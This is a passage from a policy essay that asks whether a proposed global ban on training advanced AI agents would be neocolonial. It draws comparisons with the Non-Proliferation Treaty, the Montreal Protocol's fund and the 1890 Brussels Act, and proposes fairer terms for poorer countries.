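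| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may keep what others give up | Five states, with no end date | Developing countries, for some extra years | Owners of existing models |
| What poorer parties get | Help with peaceful nuclear energy, no amount set | More time and a fund | Security and access to AI infrastructure, no amount set |
| What outsiders lose | Most nuclear trade, though suppliers exempted India in 2008 | Trade in the restricted chemicals | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |

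### Protection as a justification

Supporters of a ban can reply that letting the AI race continue is the colonial policy, because a few companies in two countries are risking everyone's lives without asking countries such as Somalia or Tonga. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He named concentration of power as one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

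Rough arithmetic supports the view that a ban could benefit poor countries. If the gains from general agents followed computing capacity and deaths from a loss of control followed population, Africa would receive 1 percent of the gains and suffer 18 percent of the deaths. The ban would then be worth having for Africa at about one-eighteenth of the risk that would justify it for the world as a whole. The assumption about gains is probably too pessimistic, because a country with few doctors might benefit more from a cheap medical agent than a country with many, even if the data center were abroad. Still, poor countries would have to gain a great deal from agents to make up for a risk they share in full.

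Critics can reply that colonial powers also claimed to be protecting people. According to Anghie, Vitoria wanted Spain to govern the peoples of the Americas as a guardian governs children. After the First World War, the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under trustees, mostly Britain and France, for the "well being and development" of their inhabitants. One British official hoped to leave Iraq with Arab institutions "while pulling the strings ourselves."

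The Brussels Act of 1890, an older treaty, comes even closer to a ban on technology. The colonial powers and other states agreed to suppress the African slave trade and to prohibit the import of modern rifles across most of tropical Africa, with exceptions for the forces of the colonial governments. Guns did help sustain the slave trade, but the prohibition also made Africa easier to conquer.

So the enforcers of an AI ban could be right about the danger and still use it to their advantage. But the colonial governments never accepted the restrictions they imposed on others. If American and Chinese inspectors shut down American and Chinese agents first, the comparison with 1890 would lose most of its force. It would be weaker still if scientists from the countries concerned could judge the danger for themselves, which is one use for the UN's scientific panel.

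The charge can also be a pretext, since a government that makes it may be speaking for one well-connected company rather than for its people. Anghie acknowledges that postcolonial states have committed brutalities and have sometimes treated minorities and smaller neighbors in colonial ways. If State N's agent escaped, it might first harm neighboring states, which never agreed to the training run.

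### What the ozone treaty offers

Industrialized countries had produced and used most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in the 1987 Montreal Protocol they asked everyone to give them up. For China and India, this meant abandoning a cheap coolant just as ordinary families began to buy refrigerators. Both stayed out at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund for developing countries, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

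The treaty gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply. Industrialized countries ended nearly all production of the best-known group, the chlorofluorocarbons, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The fund pays the additional cost of switching to substitutes and has approved more than $4 billion. Developing countries hold seven of the fourteen seats on its executive committee. They also won unusual protection from enforcement. If a developing country reports that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived, the others may not start proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider the case.

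Indian companies that wanted to make a substitute coolant complained that the foreign firms with the technology asked for very high prices or a controlling share of the business.

Most of this could apply to AI, but not the extra years. The ozone layer could survive another decade of modest use because each refrigerator does only a little damage, whereas a single escaped agent might do all the harm at once. The computation needed to train a given capability also falls quickly. If it kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and a country with a ten-year exemption could build almost anything.

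A better arrangement would ban the training of new agents everywhere from the first day, but still have rich countries go first in withdrawing existing ones. The leading countries would withdraw theirs at once, while poorer countries would get a few years to replace the weaker agents that their clinics and tax offices already use. Because agents still in use could do harm, the extra time should cover only systems that inspectors have examined.

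### Sharing permitted AI

Scher and colleagues suggest "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as a reward for joining. If this meant renting time in an American data center, it would closely resemble the offer India rejected in the 1960s of a service in place of the technology. The owner could raise the price or end the service during an unrelated dispute. Nkrumah counted payments to a government among the means of controlling it, so even generous aid could prove the critics right if the enforcers could stop it at will.

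He also thought that only multilateral aid was effective. Like the ozone fund, an AI fund could give developing countries half the seats on its board. It could pay for inspected data centers that those countries own, and for engineers to run them. The ozone fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, which would buy about 31,000 H100s at 2025 prices, not counting buildings and power. That is less than a third of the number the company xAI put into one data center in 2024. But because the ban would cap the size of each run, 31,000 chips could carry out about 190 of the largest permitted runs at once, so sharing would be much cheaper under a ban than in an open race.

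The treaty could also require companies that receive an exception for a narrow tool to license it to all parties on the same terms. Without this rule, poor countries might have the same trouble with patents that the Indian coolant makers had. The treaty could also require the technical body to publish every exception.

The fund should not pay countries to abandon prohibited projects. State N's developer has about $9 million worth of chips, so buying it out would cost far less than a military strike. But other companies might then start training runs to be paid for stopping. Something similar happened under a UN carbon-credit scheme in the 2000s. Chemical factories, mostly in China and India, earned so much for destroying a waste gas that some apparently produced more of it. Rewards for joining the treaty carry less of this risk.

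States outside the treaty are harder to help. The coalition could sell them chips for particular data centers that admit inspectors, much as India accepts nuclear inspections at particular sites. This would answer the complaint about hospitals. It would also weaken their incentive to join, so members should get better terms.

Governments already have forums for discussing these issues. In May 2026, China and Zambia chaired a UN meeting on building AI capacity that more than 120 representatives attended, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Such meetings have not yet produced anything on the scale of the ozone fund.

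### What each route can answer

A treaty body could answer more of the charge than any other enforcer. It could apply the same limit to all its members, shut down the leading states' agents first, run a fund and publish exceptions. If a member did not receive the chips it was promised, the treaty could suspend proceedings against it, as the Montreal Protocol does. The body could show that membership was worth having, but it could not claim that State N had accepted any of these terms.

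The Security Council could also write a formally equal rule and protect ordinary users from its sanctions. In December 2022 it exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, and it could exempt medical computing too. But it has no fund for sharing technology, and its permanent members could veto measures against themselves. An objection that Anghie raises also applies to the Council's claim that State N consented. After decolonization, Western governments told new states that accepting the existing rules was a condition of sovereignty, while refusing to be bound by rules the new states had proposed. State N signed the UN Charter, so the legal argument stands, but a former colony may not regard signing as a free choice.

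A coalition of chip suppliers could answer the complaint about poverty quickly, because its members own the chips and have the money. It could do little about the complaint over control, because it could refuse to replace any chip it gave away, and the recipients could not turn to a rival supplier.

When one state acts alone, the charge of neocolonialism depends almost entirely on what that state does at home. A government that bombed State N for training a powerful agent while running its own would fit the charge perfectly, but one that had already shut down its own agents could at least deny that it was protecting a lead. The shutdown would not make its strike any more lawful, and the people of State N would still get nothing in exchange for what they lost.

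### An offer that would test the charge

Supporters and critics could learn most from a written offer. The United States and China would commit to withdraw their own agents by a certain date, pay a stated sum into a fund they did not control, and let inspected data centers in other countries buy chips. If Bangladesh, Somalia and others then joined, as China and India joined the Montreal Protocol, that would show they had objected to the terms. If they still refused, the reason would probably be that they doubted the danger itself or rejected any foreign limit on their technology, and more money would not change their minds. If Washington or Beijing would not make the offer, other governments would have good reason to think the ban was aimed at them.

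Once the ban began, anyone could check the charge by looking at who received the exceptions and where the permitted chips were. The critics would be right if, ten years later, Africa still had 1 percent of the world's computing capacity and American and Chinese companies were selling it the best narrow tools.
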